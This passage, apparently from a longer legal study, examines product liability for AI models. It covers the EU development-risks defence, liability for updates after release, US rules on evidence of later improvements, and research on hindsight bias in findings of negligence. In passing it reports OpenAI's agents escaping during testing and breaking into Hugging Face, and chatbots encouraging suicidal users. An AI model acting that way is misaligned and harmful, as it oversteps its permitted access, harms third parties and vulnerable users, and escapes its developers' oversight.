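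Mr Justice Burton held that the blood was defective and that the defence failed. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case*, a law firm's summary, explains that the blood services knew a bag might be infected, and that their inability to detect the virus in a particular bag was irrelevant. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Liability for defective blood products* states that the defence also fails if the producer should have known of the defect from accessible information. Before ruling, Burton noted that if the claimants were right about the law, "little if any" of the evidence on the history of hepatitis screening would matter. He had heard it anyway, in case a higher court disagreed with him.

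A Dutch court had reached the opposite result two years earlier. Burton described its decision in his judgment, much of which appears in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*. A patient named Scholten had caught HIV from blood supplied by the Sanquin foundation. Sanquin screened its donors' blood, but this donor had caught the virus so recently that no test could yet detect it. Sanquin put the risk of such an infection at one in a million. The County Court of Amsterdam held in February 1999 that the blood was defective, because the public did not know of this small risk and was entitled to expect blood free of HIV. But the court accepted the development-risks defence, so Scholten lost.

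The two decisions are hard to reconcile. Sanquin, like the English services, knew that an infected donation could slip through. Its risk was much smaller, one in a million rather than one in a hundred, but it was just as well known. The courts disagreed about what a producer must be unable to discover. Article 7(e) referred to "the existence of the defect", which the Amsterdam court took to mean the virus in the bag that Scholten received and the London court took to mean the general risk that bags might carry a virus.

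The English reading fits the purpose of the defence better. A producer that knows one product in a hundred is dangerous can warn people, buy insurance, raise its price or stop selling, but it can do none of these things about a danger nobody suspects. Germany's Federal Supreme Court, which has far more authority than a county court in Amsterdam, had also rejected the defence in 1995. A mineral water bottle had exploded because of a hairline crack, even though the factory used the latest technology and inspected its bottles seven times. The German bottler was liable for an invisible crack in glass when an English hospital in 1954 was not, partly because the law was different and partly because such cracks were well known by the 1990s.

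None of these rulings settles the matter for the whole EU. The German and Dutch judgments do not bind courts in other member states, and the United Kingdom has left the Union.

### The new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Its definition of a product expressly includes software, which lawyers had struggled to fit into the old definition. The 1985 directive still covers older products, so a European who sued over the model released in March 2026 would first have to argue that the model was a product.

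The defence remains in Article 11(1)(e). A company is exempt if it proves "that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" during a specified period "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". The word "objective" comes from the 1997 judgment. The specified period is either the moment of release or the time when the product was within the manufacturer's control, which may last for years if a developer keeps updating its model. The new text replaces "the existence of the defect" with "the defectiveness". This change perhaps favours the English reading, but it isn't clear enough to rule out the Dutch one.

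AI developers can still plead the development-risks defence, though Article 11(2) is easy to misread as banning it for software. That provision removes only a different exemption, the one for defects that probably arose after release, when the cause is software under the manufacturer's control.

Article 18 allows states to exclude the defence. A state may keep existing measures that make companies liable for undiscoverable defects if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new or amended measure must be "limited to specific categories of products", "justified by public interest objectives" and proportionate. The state must also send the proposed measure to the Commission and wait six months, unless the Commission gives its opinion sooner.

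Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products. Spain excluded it for medicines and food and, according to Izquierdo Grau, France and Germany did so for blood products and pharmaceuticals. The Commission's 2022 proposal for the new directive would have ended such exceptions, but national governments insisted on keeping them. Because the extra conditions apply only to new and amended measures, a state with a general exclusion can keep it, and that exclusion would presumably cover AI now that software is a product. A state with an exclusion only for medicines would have to pass and justify a new measure to cover AI.

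The same defect in the same model could therefore lead to compensation in one country and not in another. Izquierdo Grau foresaw this in 2024, when the governments' version was still a draft, and hoped that the Commission's opinions would keep national laws reasonably uniform.

The deadline for member states to bring the directive into national law is also 9 December 2026. States have missed such deadlines before. They had until July 1988 to implement the 1985 directive, but France did not do so until 1998. A directive works through national law, so people in a state that is late this time may have to rely on an older statute that does not mention software. Courts can reduce this problem by interpreting existing statutes in line with the directive, as Burton did with the British one, but the wording of a statute limits how far they can go.

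### Unexpected behaviour from an AI model

AI models are known to sometimes behave in ways their developers did not expect. If that general knowledge makes the risk a known one, then no AI developer can use the defence under the English reading.

Izquierdo Grau comes close to this position. Other scholars had argued that AI products are inherently unpredictable, so producers should bear the risk. Izquierdo Grau agrees that this unpredictability "cannot be considered an unknown risk" and concludes that the defence should be kept mainly for medicines and food.

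Part of the argument rests on self-driving cars. According to Izquierdo Grau, a car's decisions draw on data from its own driving and from the rest of the fleet, which leaves little room for surprises. This is unconvincing for general-purpose models, because OpenAI's agents also learned from enormous amounts of data and it was still hard to predict that they would break into Hugging Face. The claim that data leaves little room for surprises is also hard to reconcile with the main argument, which depends on AI being unpredictable.

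The main argument would rule out the defence even for drug companies, and Izquierdo Grau wants to keep it for them. People knew long before thalidomide that drugs could have unexpected side effects, so if such general knowledge ruled out the defence, it would never have protected a drug company. The blood services in the hepatitis case had much more specific knowledge. They knew what the danger was and roughly how often it occurred, so the case does not show that a vague awareness of possible trouble is enough to rule out the defence.

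At the other extreme, a developer might say that nobody could have discovered that this model would give this answer to this exact sequence of messages. That would nearly always be true, so the defence would protect almost every developer. A court needs something in between. It could borrow from negligence law, which requires only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, and ask whether accessible knowledge could have revealed that the model was prone to this kind of failure.

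The outcome would then depend on the kind of failure and on which court's reading prevails:

| Failure | If a known risk defeats the defence (London) | If the individual defect must be detectable (Amsterdam) |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a suicidal user, as earlier ones have | Defence fails | Probably fails, because existing tests can find it |
| A user gets past a safeguard with a trick that no one had tried, of a familiar type | Probably fails | May succeed |
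| A model fails in a way that nobody had described and no existing method would reveal | May succeed | May succeed |

Even the last row covers fewer cases than it seems to. Most people who expose a fault in a language model do so by typing ordinary text, which a tester could have typed before release. The developer would have to argue that there are too many possible conversations for anyone to have been expected to find the one that exposed the fault.

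Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of every 10 million, at random. A developer that tests a million conversations has just under a 10% chance of seeing the fault. To have a 95% chance, it would need to test about 30 million. If the public then has 100 million conversations with the model each week, about ten will contain a dangerous answer. The developer knew how to discover the fault and lacked only the money or patience for a longer test. In negligence, that could well be a good defence. But Article 11 does not mention money, and a court that read it literally would reject the defence.

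This defence is probably hardest for developers to use when the defect is a security flaw. Izquierdo Grau finds it hard to imagine a vulnerability that nobody could have detected or foreseen, because so much is already known about the weaknesses of digital products and the EU plans to create a shared database of them. This may go too far, since attackers sometimes invent new techniques, but most attacks on AI models are variations on familiar ones.

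Izquierdo Grau quotes two specialists in transport law, Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, who predicted that the defence would play a key role for self-driving vehicles despite its "very high requirements". A frontier developer has little to lose by pleading the defence, so it will probably do so often, but the requirements seem high enough that it will rarely succeed.

### Does the defence encourage innovation?

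The usual argument for the defence is that companies would develop fewer new products if they had to pay for dangers they could not have found. A study for the European Commission, done under a 2002 contract, supported this argument. It found that the defence spares companies from diverting research money into insurance, and probably helps keep insurance costs stable and the number of lawsuits reasonable. It also found that the defence encourages companies to keep up with the latest knowledge, because those that fall behind cannot use it. When the Commission consulted the public before its 2022 proposal, most consumer and business organisations opposed abolishing the defence, according to Izquierdo Grau, although legal scholars were more divided.

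The argument has some force for AI. An insurer can price a risk it has seen before, such as infected blood, but has little evidence for pricing a kind of failure that has never happened. Small developers could find insurance unaffordable. Large developers could more easily pay claims from their own funds, so abolishing the defence might strengthen the companies that already dominate the field.

But the evidence is old and general, and the study was written with conventional industries in mind. Germany has made drug companies liable for undiscoverable dangers since its Medicines Act of 1976, and it still has a large pharmaceutical industry. This does not show that the rule did no harm, but it makes dire predictions less believable. If the defence rarely succeeds for AI, as seems likely, abolishing it would change developers' expected costs only a little. The innovation argument is strongest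 if courts apply the defence generously, and the case law gives little reason to expect that.

American courts have argued about the same trade-off. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), workers and their families sued asbestos manufacturers for failing to warn of the material's dangers. The manufacturers replied that nobody could have known of them at the time. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to consider this "state-of-the-art" defence. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that liability would encourage them to invest in safety research. It also doubted that a jury could sensibly decide what scientists could have discovered decades earlier.

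Two years later, the same court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), which concerned an antibiotic that discoloured a child's teeth. It held that a drug company's duty to warn depended on the knowledge reasonably available when it sold the drug, and that the company had to prove the information was not available. New Jersey's rule was now close to the European defence. The burden of proof was the same, but the standard was more forgiving because knowledge had to be reasonably available or obtainable, rather than just accessible somewhere.

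The best reply to the innovation argument is *Beshada*'s point that a company that must pay for undiscoverable dangers has a reason to do research that could make them discoverable. Choi's objection, that liability is useless as a signal when developers do not know how to prevent a harm, is weaker when a company can fund the missing research itself. A handful of frontier developers do much of the world's research on the safety of their own models, so they are better placed to expand what is known about their products' dangers than most manufacturers have ever been.

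### The AI Liability Directive and its possible return

Under the product liability rules, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage or data loss, with exceptions for property and data they use for work. Hugging Face could not have claimed over the July 2026 break-in because it is a company. The agents were also being tested at the time, and the rules apply to products that a company has released or begun to use commercially.

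Victims outside these rules must usually prove fault under national law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make that easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, links the withdrawal to the Commission's campaign to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Explaining the withdrawal to the European Parliament on 22 October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance" among national governments in the Council and expected no agreement soon. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that he also said the AI Act and the new product liability rules cover some of the same issues.

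By then, the incidents with AI agents had revived the subject. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a debate over who should be responsible for harm during testing, before release. Socialist and Green members of the Parliament want new legislation. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a law that covers testing and development. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

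The centre-right disagrees. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member who helped lead the Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, said that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, answered that its fines may punish a company without compensating anyone it has harmed. He is right that a regulator's fine does not compensate victims, who still have to prove fault and causation when a model has acted on its own.

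The opponents of reviving the directive have a better argument about timing, because the new product liability rules have not yet produced a judgment about AI and nobody knows how much of the gap they will fill. Waiting would not help companies such as Hugging Face, which the rules exclude. But if a revived directive only made fault easier to prove, the court would still have to judge the developer's past decision by working out what a careful developer would have done before the agents escaped.

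## Products updated after release, and later improvements as evidence

A frontier AI company usually keeps control of its model after release, unlike a bottler, which loses control of a bottle when it is sold. A hosted model runs on computers that the company controls, so the company can change, restrict or withdraw it at any time after release. It can also watch for suspicious requests and suspend individual users, as Ramakrishnan points out. Judging the company only by what it could have known on release day would ignore its later decisions to leave the model running.

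It can also be hard to tell which release a user was using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. One of them, DeepSeek, has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name several times. Companies can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, for example by rewriting its standing instructions or adjusting the filters around it. All nine companies gave their versions dated or numbered names, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in use was the one its safety documents described. Someone injured by a hosted model would probably need the company's internal records to prove which version was responsible.

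### The period of control in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) extends the relevant time for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises changes to the product, or is merely able to supply updates. A company that hosts a model therefore controls it until the company shuts it down. The directive's recitals, or opening explanatory paragraphs, confirm that software is a product even when people use it through the cloud.

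A manufacturer's control over a product after release affects its liability in three ways. If that control ended after release, a court considers the moment it ended when deciding whether the product was defective. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release, but not if the cause was its own software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. The development-risks defence depends on what science could have revealed while the manufacturer controlled the product.

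Suppose a company releases a hosted model in January 2027 with a weakness that no one could have discovered using the knowledge accessible at the time. Researchers publish the weakness in April, and the company patches it in September. The model injures one person in March, another in June and a third in October.

For the March injury, the company has a good argument that nobody could have discovered the weakness by then. But the company still controlled the model in April, when the weakness became public, so a court that read the directive very literally might hold that the defect was discoverable "during the period" of control. The company would then be liable for the March injury because of knowledge that did not exist until April. It would be more sensible to ignore anything learned after the injury, though the directive does not expressly require this.

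By June the defence probably fails. Article 11 refers to knowledge at release "or" during the period of control, so the company might argue that it may choose the earlier date. But the recital on this defence mentions only the period of control, and the company's reading would make the extension pointless. The company also could not argue that the model became unsafe only when attackers read the April paper, because the company had failed to supply a necessary update. Arguing that two months was too short to write a good patch would not help either, because the company could have restricted the model in the meantime.

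A company can patch a hosted model for everyone at once, so the October injury needs an explanation. The patch may have been incomplete, or some customers may still have been using the old version. The defence would fail in either case, because the weakness was public knowledge by then. If the patch had instead introduced a new weakness, the company would be responsible for its update, but the court would have to ask again whether anyone could have discovered that weakness.

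The recitals state that the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates. A company can leave a known weakness in place, but it may have to compensate anyone the weakness injures.

### Models that users download

Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Ramakrishnan notes that the developer can then no longer monitor or correct the model's behaviour. If the developer in the example had published the model's weights, the March claim would look much the same, but the later claims would depend on whether the developer still had control of the model.

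The developer can publish corrected weights in September, which arguably makes it "able to supply" an update. On that reading, the defence fails for the June injury because of the April paper. The developer would reply that it cannot change copies already on other people's computers, and that new weights are a new model. If a court agreed that control ended in January, the defence might succeed even in October. The directive's definition seems to favour the first reading, but no court has yet interpreted it.

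An owner who ignored the September patch is in a weaker position. Under the recitals, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update that the owner failed to install, and a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was negligent in this way. The outcome is less clear when a business ignores the patch and its customer is hurt. The customer did nothing wrong, and under Article 13 a third party's failure does not reduce the liability of a manufacturer whose product was defective.

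| Injury | Defence for a hosted model | Defence for a model downloaded in January |
|---|---|---|
| March | May succeed | May succeed |
| June | Probably fails | Depends on whether the developer still has control |
| October | Fails if the patch left the weakness in place | Depends on control, and an owner who ignored the patch may recover little or nothing |

Many downloadable models may be exempt from these rules, because the directive excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that shares a model for research would probably qualify. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services has a weaker case, because supplying a product free of charge can still be commercial. If a company builds the university's model into a product it sells, it can be liable for the model's defects.

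### When an update creates a new product

The law treats a product as new after a large enough update, called a "substantial modification". Product safety rules may set their own threshold for this. If they don't, an update qualifies when it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or changes a hazard or increases the risk. The ten-year limit on claims then restarts. A model from March 2026 might move from the 1985 directive to the new one if its developer substantially modified it in 2027.

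This test works badly for systems that change all the time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) examines a similar test, designed for separate software patches, in the European Commission's guide to product rules, and calls its mismatch with continuously adapting AI agents the "deepest structural tension" in the current framework. The liability directive's recitals extend its test to AI systems that keep learning and date the new product from when the modification "is actually made", but a gradual change has no such date. If a developer updates a model every week and each update raises its risk by 1%, the risk is about 64% higher after 50 weeks, even though no single update looked like a new product.

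For a hosted model the difficulty mostly affects the ten-year limit, since the company's continuing control already extends the period that a court examines.

### American duties after a sale

American law also recognises that a manufacturer may have duties after a sale, but they are narrower. The main statement of them is section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that state courts can choose to adopt. Under section 10 a seller must warn people after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. That requires all of the following:

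- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- The seller can identify the people to warn and reasonably assume they are unaware of the risk.
- A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court adopted this rule in *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001), a case about a snow blower. Ariens sold the machine in 1966, and studies in 1971 and 1975 described the dangers of such machines. John Lewis bought it second-hand in 1982 and lost four fingers to its blades in 1988. The court held that Ariens had no duty to warn him, because the company could not reasonably have been expected to find someone who acquired the machine 16 years after the original sale.

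That excuse would rarely help the company in the example, which knows who its account holders are and could warn them before their next conversation. A developer of downloadable weights is closer to Ariens, since it may not know who has a copy. But a lower court in Lewis's case suggested that some dangers might be urgent enough to require a warning over the internet, and a notice on the model's download page would cost almost nothing.

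The Massachusetts court specified that the duty to warn does not require sellers to tell users about safer designs, so a company that launches a safer model does not have to tell users of the old one about it. If the old model has a substantial hidden risk, however, the company still has a duty to warn them of that risk.

Section 10 was written for sellers who no longer have the product. A company still running a model in June could do much more than warn people, and a plaintiff could argue that ordinary negligence law applies to its decision to keep the model running. The court would then ask what a reasonable company would have done after reading the April paper. It would allow reasonable time to respond, but that might be only days for a temporary filter, even if a proper patch took until September.

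States differ on these duties. The Massachusetts court noted that a federal appeals court had predicted that Nebraska would reject any duty to warn after sale. Riker's *After The Sale* describes a New Jersey statute on dangers that a manufacturer discovers, or should discover, after the product "leaves its control". That wording fits a snow blower better than a hosted model, which may never leave the company's control.

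The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would classify frontier models as products and have courts consider whether a developer monitored its model after release and had a process for promptly updating or withdrawing it. Courts would apply the state of the art "at the time of the conduct in question", so they would judge a failure to act in June by the state of the art that June. Meeting that standard would not always protect a developer from liability. The bill would also cover models released before it took effect if the harm occurred afterward, whereas the new European rules depend on when the product reached the market.

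### Can a later improvement prove an earlier fault?

The person injured in June would want to cite the September patch as evidence that the company could have fixed the weakness sooner. European courts may consider the patch, but under Article 7(3) they may not find the earlier version defective solely because a better version or an update came later.

In American federal courts, *Rule 407* (2010) of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning if the measure would have made the injury less likely. The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that a repair is not an admission of fault, since people also make repairs after pure accidents. It cited Baron Bramwell, an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that because "the world gets wiser as it gets older", people must have been foolish before.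 The committee gave more weight to a practical reason, that people should not be discouraged from making things safer.

*Rule 407*, in its current wording from 2011, lets a judge admit evidence of later improvements for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the defendant disputes it, proving that a precaution was feasible. A defendant can usually keep the evidence out by conceding feasibility. An AI company could often do this with little harm to its defense, by admitting that it could have added a filter in January but arguing that it had no reason to. Arguing that a filter would have made the model useless would be riskier, because the plaintiff could ask to show that the company added one in September and kept its customers.

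The rule also covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's injury. The September patch is inadmissible to prove fault for the March or June injuries, but the rule does not stop the person injured in October from using it. A court that heard all three claims together would have to tell the jury to consider the patch for the October plaintiff but ignore it when deciding fault for the other two.

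In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*, a 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida applied the rule to software that a company could update remotely. In April 2019, a Tesla with the Autopilot driving system hit a parked car in Key Largo, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla later made changes to Autopilot, including a December 2023 recall carried out through a software update that, among other things, made the car alert drivers more often.

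The judge ruled that the plaintiffs could not use the later changes to prove Tesla's fault. But she allowed evidence of the recall to show that the precautions were feasible, because Tesla was describing Autopilot as state of the art. This part of the ruling is less convincing. Tesla had said it did not dispute that the update was feasible, as the judge acknowledged in a footnote, and an update from 2023 does not by itself show what was possible in 2019. The same four-year gap would be a serious problem in an AI case, where a safeguard may become practical within months.

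The judge also allowed evidence that Tesla knew about a defect and failed to make changes, as long as the plaintiffs used it to seek punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish) and based it on sufficiently similar incidents. Rule 407 protects companies only when they make improvements, so it does not cover a failure to fix a known problem.

### New model versions and revised safety frameworks

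Courts appear not to have decided whether a new version of a general-purpose model counts as a remedial measure. The wording of the rule favours the developer, because it covers changes that would have made the injury less likely and does not mention the reason for them. But developers release new versions every few months to compete, often without knowing about a particular injury. *Who Knew?*, by Boyko and Vacca, examines whether the rule should cover defendants who made a change without that knowledge. The case for excluding the evidence is weaker for these defendants, since a company that would have released the new version anyway needs little encouragement to do so. Courts would also have to separate the safety improvements from the other changes in a new model, which may be impossible if they all came from the same training.

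The rule probably covers a revised safety framework more easily. The drafting committee noted that courts had already excluded evidence of "changes in company rules" along with evidence of physical repairs. If a developer responded to the April paper by requiring a new test before every release, a plaintiff injured in March probably could not use that requirement to prove negligence. But the rule would not cover a revision that only reorganised or loosened the framework, because it would not have made the injury less likely.

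The rule may give less protection against claims that a company misled the public about safety. In *GSI Group v. Sukup Manufacturing* (2008), a federal court refused to exclude a company's revised advertising brochures, according to Law360's *Remedial Measure Evidence Use In IP Cases Needs Clarity*. The court held that the rule applied only after a traumatic event such as an accident. It relied on the word "event", which the 2011 rewording removed, but the drafters said they did not intend to change any results. A developer that corrects an exaggerated safety claim therefore cannot be sure that the correction will be excluded from evidence.

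It is also uncertain whether the rule covers a competitor's improvements. Its text does not specify who must take the measure, but the main reason for the rule hardly applies, because a company is unlikely to leave its own model unimproved for fear of harming a rival's defence. Even if a court admits the evidence, it may limit its use to feasibility, as the court in *Sappington* did with a later industry standard.

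Families have filed several of the suits against OpenAI in state courts, which follow their own rules of evidence. Iowa's *Rule 5.407* lets plaintiffs use later measures as evidence in some strict liability and warranty claims. Texas's *Rule 407* matches the federal rule on repairs but adds that a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser is admissible to prove the defect. If a Texas court treated a model as a product and its subscribers as purchasers, an email warning them about the April weakness could become evidence against the company, even if the law required the warning.

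## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of fault

Courts can sometimes stop a jury from hearing about a later patch, but they can hardly hide the injury, because without it there would usually be no lawsuit. Jurors therefore have to judge how risky a decision looked in advance while knowing that it ended badly. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1970s and found that two separate biases distort them, hindsight bias and outcome bias.

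Research on hindsight bias began with Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical, political and clinical cases and told some of them how each case had ended. Those who were told an ending rated it as more probable than other people did, even when the report was false. The ending also changed which details of the case they thought were relevant. Most did not notice that it had influenced them. In further experiments, people who knew the ending overestimated what they would have known without it and what others had known without it. A juror who did the same would overestimate what a developer knew when it released its model.

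Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when its risk seems the same. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) describes an experiment by Baron and Hershey about a heart bypass operation. All the participants knew that 8% of patients die from the operation, but those who read that it had succeeded thought better of the surgeon's decision to operate than those who read that it had failed.

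An expert witness might correct hindsight bias but not outcome bias. In the earlier monitoring example, a developer estimated a 3.8% yearly risk of a $50 million harm, and the Hand formula would have required it to spend $2 million on monitoring only if the risk was above 4%. Peters cites an estimate by the law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski that hindsight adds about 15% to the perceived probability of an event. Increasing 3.8% by 15% gives about 4.4%, which is enough to make the developer negligent. An expert could perhaps persuade jurors to accept the 3.8% estimate, but because of outcome bias they might still think the decision was bad.

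Hindsight bias seems to come from the ordinary effort to explain events. According to Peters, people who learn how a story ended rework its beginning and middle to lead to that ending. This could be a serious problem for AI developers, who may have thousands of test results, many of them odd, on file when they release a model. After an accident, an odd result that resembles it will look like a warning, and it will be hard to remember how many others looked just as worrying and led to nothing.

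### The Duluth drawbridge experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether hindsight affects findings of negligence. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about an invented dispute over a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city employed an operator while boats were using the river, but could save money by leaving the bridge unattended in winter. Without an operator to raise the bridge, ice or debris might jam under it and flood the riverbank.

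Twenty-five students heard the evidence as a planning hearing, held before the city had decided whether to pay for a winter operator. The other 51 heard almost the same evidence, from the same actors, as a trial. In the trial, the city had decided against an operator, a barge had got stuck under the bridge during the first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing.

The testimony left the risk of a flood uncertain. A meteorologist said that the river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but never as high as the bridge. The current dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector remembered it happening four or five times in 40 years. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1 million of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. The judge told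 the students at the trial to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

| Version | Students | Share who said the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Planning hearing | 25 | 24% |
| Trial | 26 | 57.7% |
| Trial with a warning about hindsight | 25 | 56.0% |

Across both versions of the trial, 56.9% of the students held the city liable for a choice that three-quarters of the students at the hearing would have made.

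In the last version, the judge reminded students that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. This made almost no difference, but the groups were too small to show that such a warning is useless. A 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from a drop of about 29 percentage points in the share who blamed the city to a rise of about 25. The evidence is stronger for the main result, that knowing about the flood raised this share. The size of that increase is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 to 54 points.

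The students' probability estimates clustered around the 10% threshold, with 14 students answering 5% and 11 answering 15%. Students who favoured the operator gave an average estimate of 15.9% at the hearing and 17.8% at the trial, while those who did not gave 7.0% and 6.5%. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that some students may have decided first whether the city was at fault and then chosen a number on the matching side of 10%, an effect known as anchoring. They still think hindsight drove the verdicts. But if students worked backwards, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect was hindsight bias and how much was outcome bias.

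Combining those averages gives an estimate of about 9% at the hearing and 13% at the trial. A shift of four percentage points was enough to reverse the majority because the evidence was evenly balanced. Knowing the outcome would probably change fewer verdicts where the precaution was obviously worthwhile or wasteful.

The experiment also differed from a real trial. Students decided alone, without discussing the case, and nobody told them that the plaintiff had to prove negligence, an instruction that might have made them more cautious about blaming the city. Planning for a flood and assigning blame for one may also be different mental tasks. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that the lack of discussion matters less than it seems, because most lawsuits settle and it is usually individual lawyers and clients who judge how strong a case is.

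### Experiments with jurors, judges and insolvency specialists

Other researchers have tested people more like those who decide real cases. In *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, LaBine and LaBine (1996) asked 297 local residents to assess therapists who had treated potentially dangerous patients. Some residents read that the patient had become violent, some that the patient had not, and the rest read nothing about the outcome. Those who read about violence rated it more foreseeable and the therapist's actions less reasonable, and they were more likely to find the therapist negligent.

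LaBine and LaBine consider this consistent with an earlier review, which estimated that among people unfamiliar with the kind of judgment involved, as many as 18% to 27% may change their decision when they learn that an event occurred. Few jurors will have judged before whether a developer tested an AI model properly.

The effect extends to punitive damages, which usually require something worse than ordinary carelessness. Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, showed jury-eligible citizens a video about a railroad. A third judged in advance whether the railroad should obey an order to stop using a hazardous section of track. The others learned that an accident had happened and decided whether the railroad was liable for punitive damages. Hastie and his colleagues found "dramatic" differences between the two groups on almost every measure. The effects were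 slightly smaller among people acting as jurors than among people giving a personal opinion, but the difference was too small to be very reassuring.

The amount of damage, $240,000 or $24 million, made no difference in that experiment. However, Peters reports that most studies have found that people assign more blame when an injury is more severe. In one, anaesthetists reviewed 21 cases of harmed patients, and their ratings of the care as appropriate fell by 31% when they believed the injury was permanent instead of temporary. Perhaps bodily harm affects people more than financial loss does. If so, a developer might face a stronger bias in a case about a teenager's death than in one about a hacked company.

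Knowing the outcome can also influence professional judges. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment in which Oeberst and Goeckenjan gave a criminal case to 84 German judges with one to eight years of trial experience. They randomly chose which judges would learn the outcome. The judges who knew about the harm rated it as more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. The higher foreseeability ratings accounted for the additional findings of negligence, which points to hindsight bias.

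Oeberst and Goeckenjan also asked whether harm in general had been foreseeable, and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. They suspected that the question was too vague and that judges who knew the outcome had it in mind when they answered. A court deciding negligence asks whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which is narrower than any harm at all but broader than the exact event. The experiment therefore does not establish how strong the bias would be on that question.

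Earlier evidence about judges was mixed. In *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020) cite one study in which judges managed to ignore what a police search had found when deciding whether the police had good grounds for it, and another in which hindsight affected judges less than mock jurors. They then ran two much larger experiments with lawyers, accountants and other insolvency specialists. Most of the participants investigate or decide on the liability of company directors, but only a few were judges.

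Participants read about a struggling company whose new chief executive proposed a risky rescue plan. Some also learned that the company later went bankrupt. In the first of the two experiments, the instructions told them to ignore the bankruptcy when they estimated how likely it had been. Of the 1,729 people who took part, the researchers analysed the answers of 633 in the first experiment and 836 in the second, after excluding those who had read the case too quickly.

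| Average judgment | Ending unknown | Company went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: rating of the plan (1 is best, 11 is worst) | 4.83 | 6.19 |
| First experiment: likelihood of bankruptcy | 48.5% | 52.1% |
| First experiment: legal responsibility (1 to 7) | 2.39 | 2.82 |
| Second experiment: rating of the plan (1 is best, 7 is worst) | 3.63 | 4.46 |
| Second experiment: likelihood of bankruptcy | 34.0% | 41.9% |
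| Second experiment: legal responsibility (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.32 |

Every difference in the table except the last is statistically significant. In the first experiment, specialists who knew about the bankruptcy rated the plan much worse, but rated bankruptcy as only slightly more likely. Outcome bias probably explains more of that result than hindsight bias does. The second experiment also included a version in which the company survived, which improved the plan's average rating to 2.53. A developer that takes a reckless risk and gets lucky may likewise receive more credit than it deserves.

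The evidence on legal responsibility is weaker, because the effect appeared only in the first experiment. Strohmaier and colleagues suggest two reasons why it did not appear in the second. Even participants who did not know the ending read about the bankruptcy as a hypothetical possibility before they answered the question about legal responsibility, and the researchers had removed a question about whether the chief executive had acted negligently. A bad outcome therefore clearly makes specialists think less of a decision, but it is less clear how often it would lead them to hold somebody liable.

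A desire to blame may partly explain this effect. Strohmaier and colleagues used belief in free will as a rough measure of how inclined people are to punish. In the second experiment, learning of the bankruptcy raised its estimated likelihood by about 12 percentage points among people who believed strongly in free will, but by less than 4 among people whose belief was weaker. There was no such gap when the company survived.

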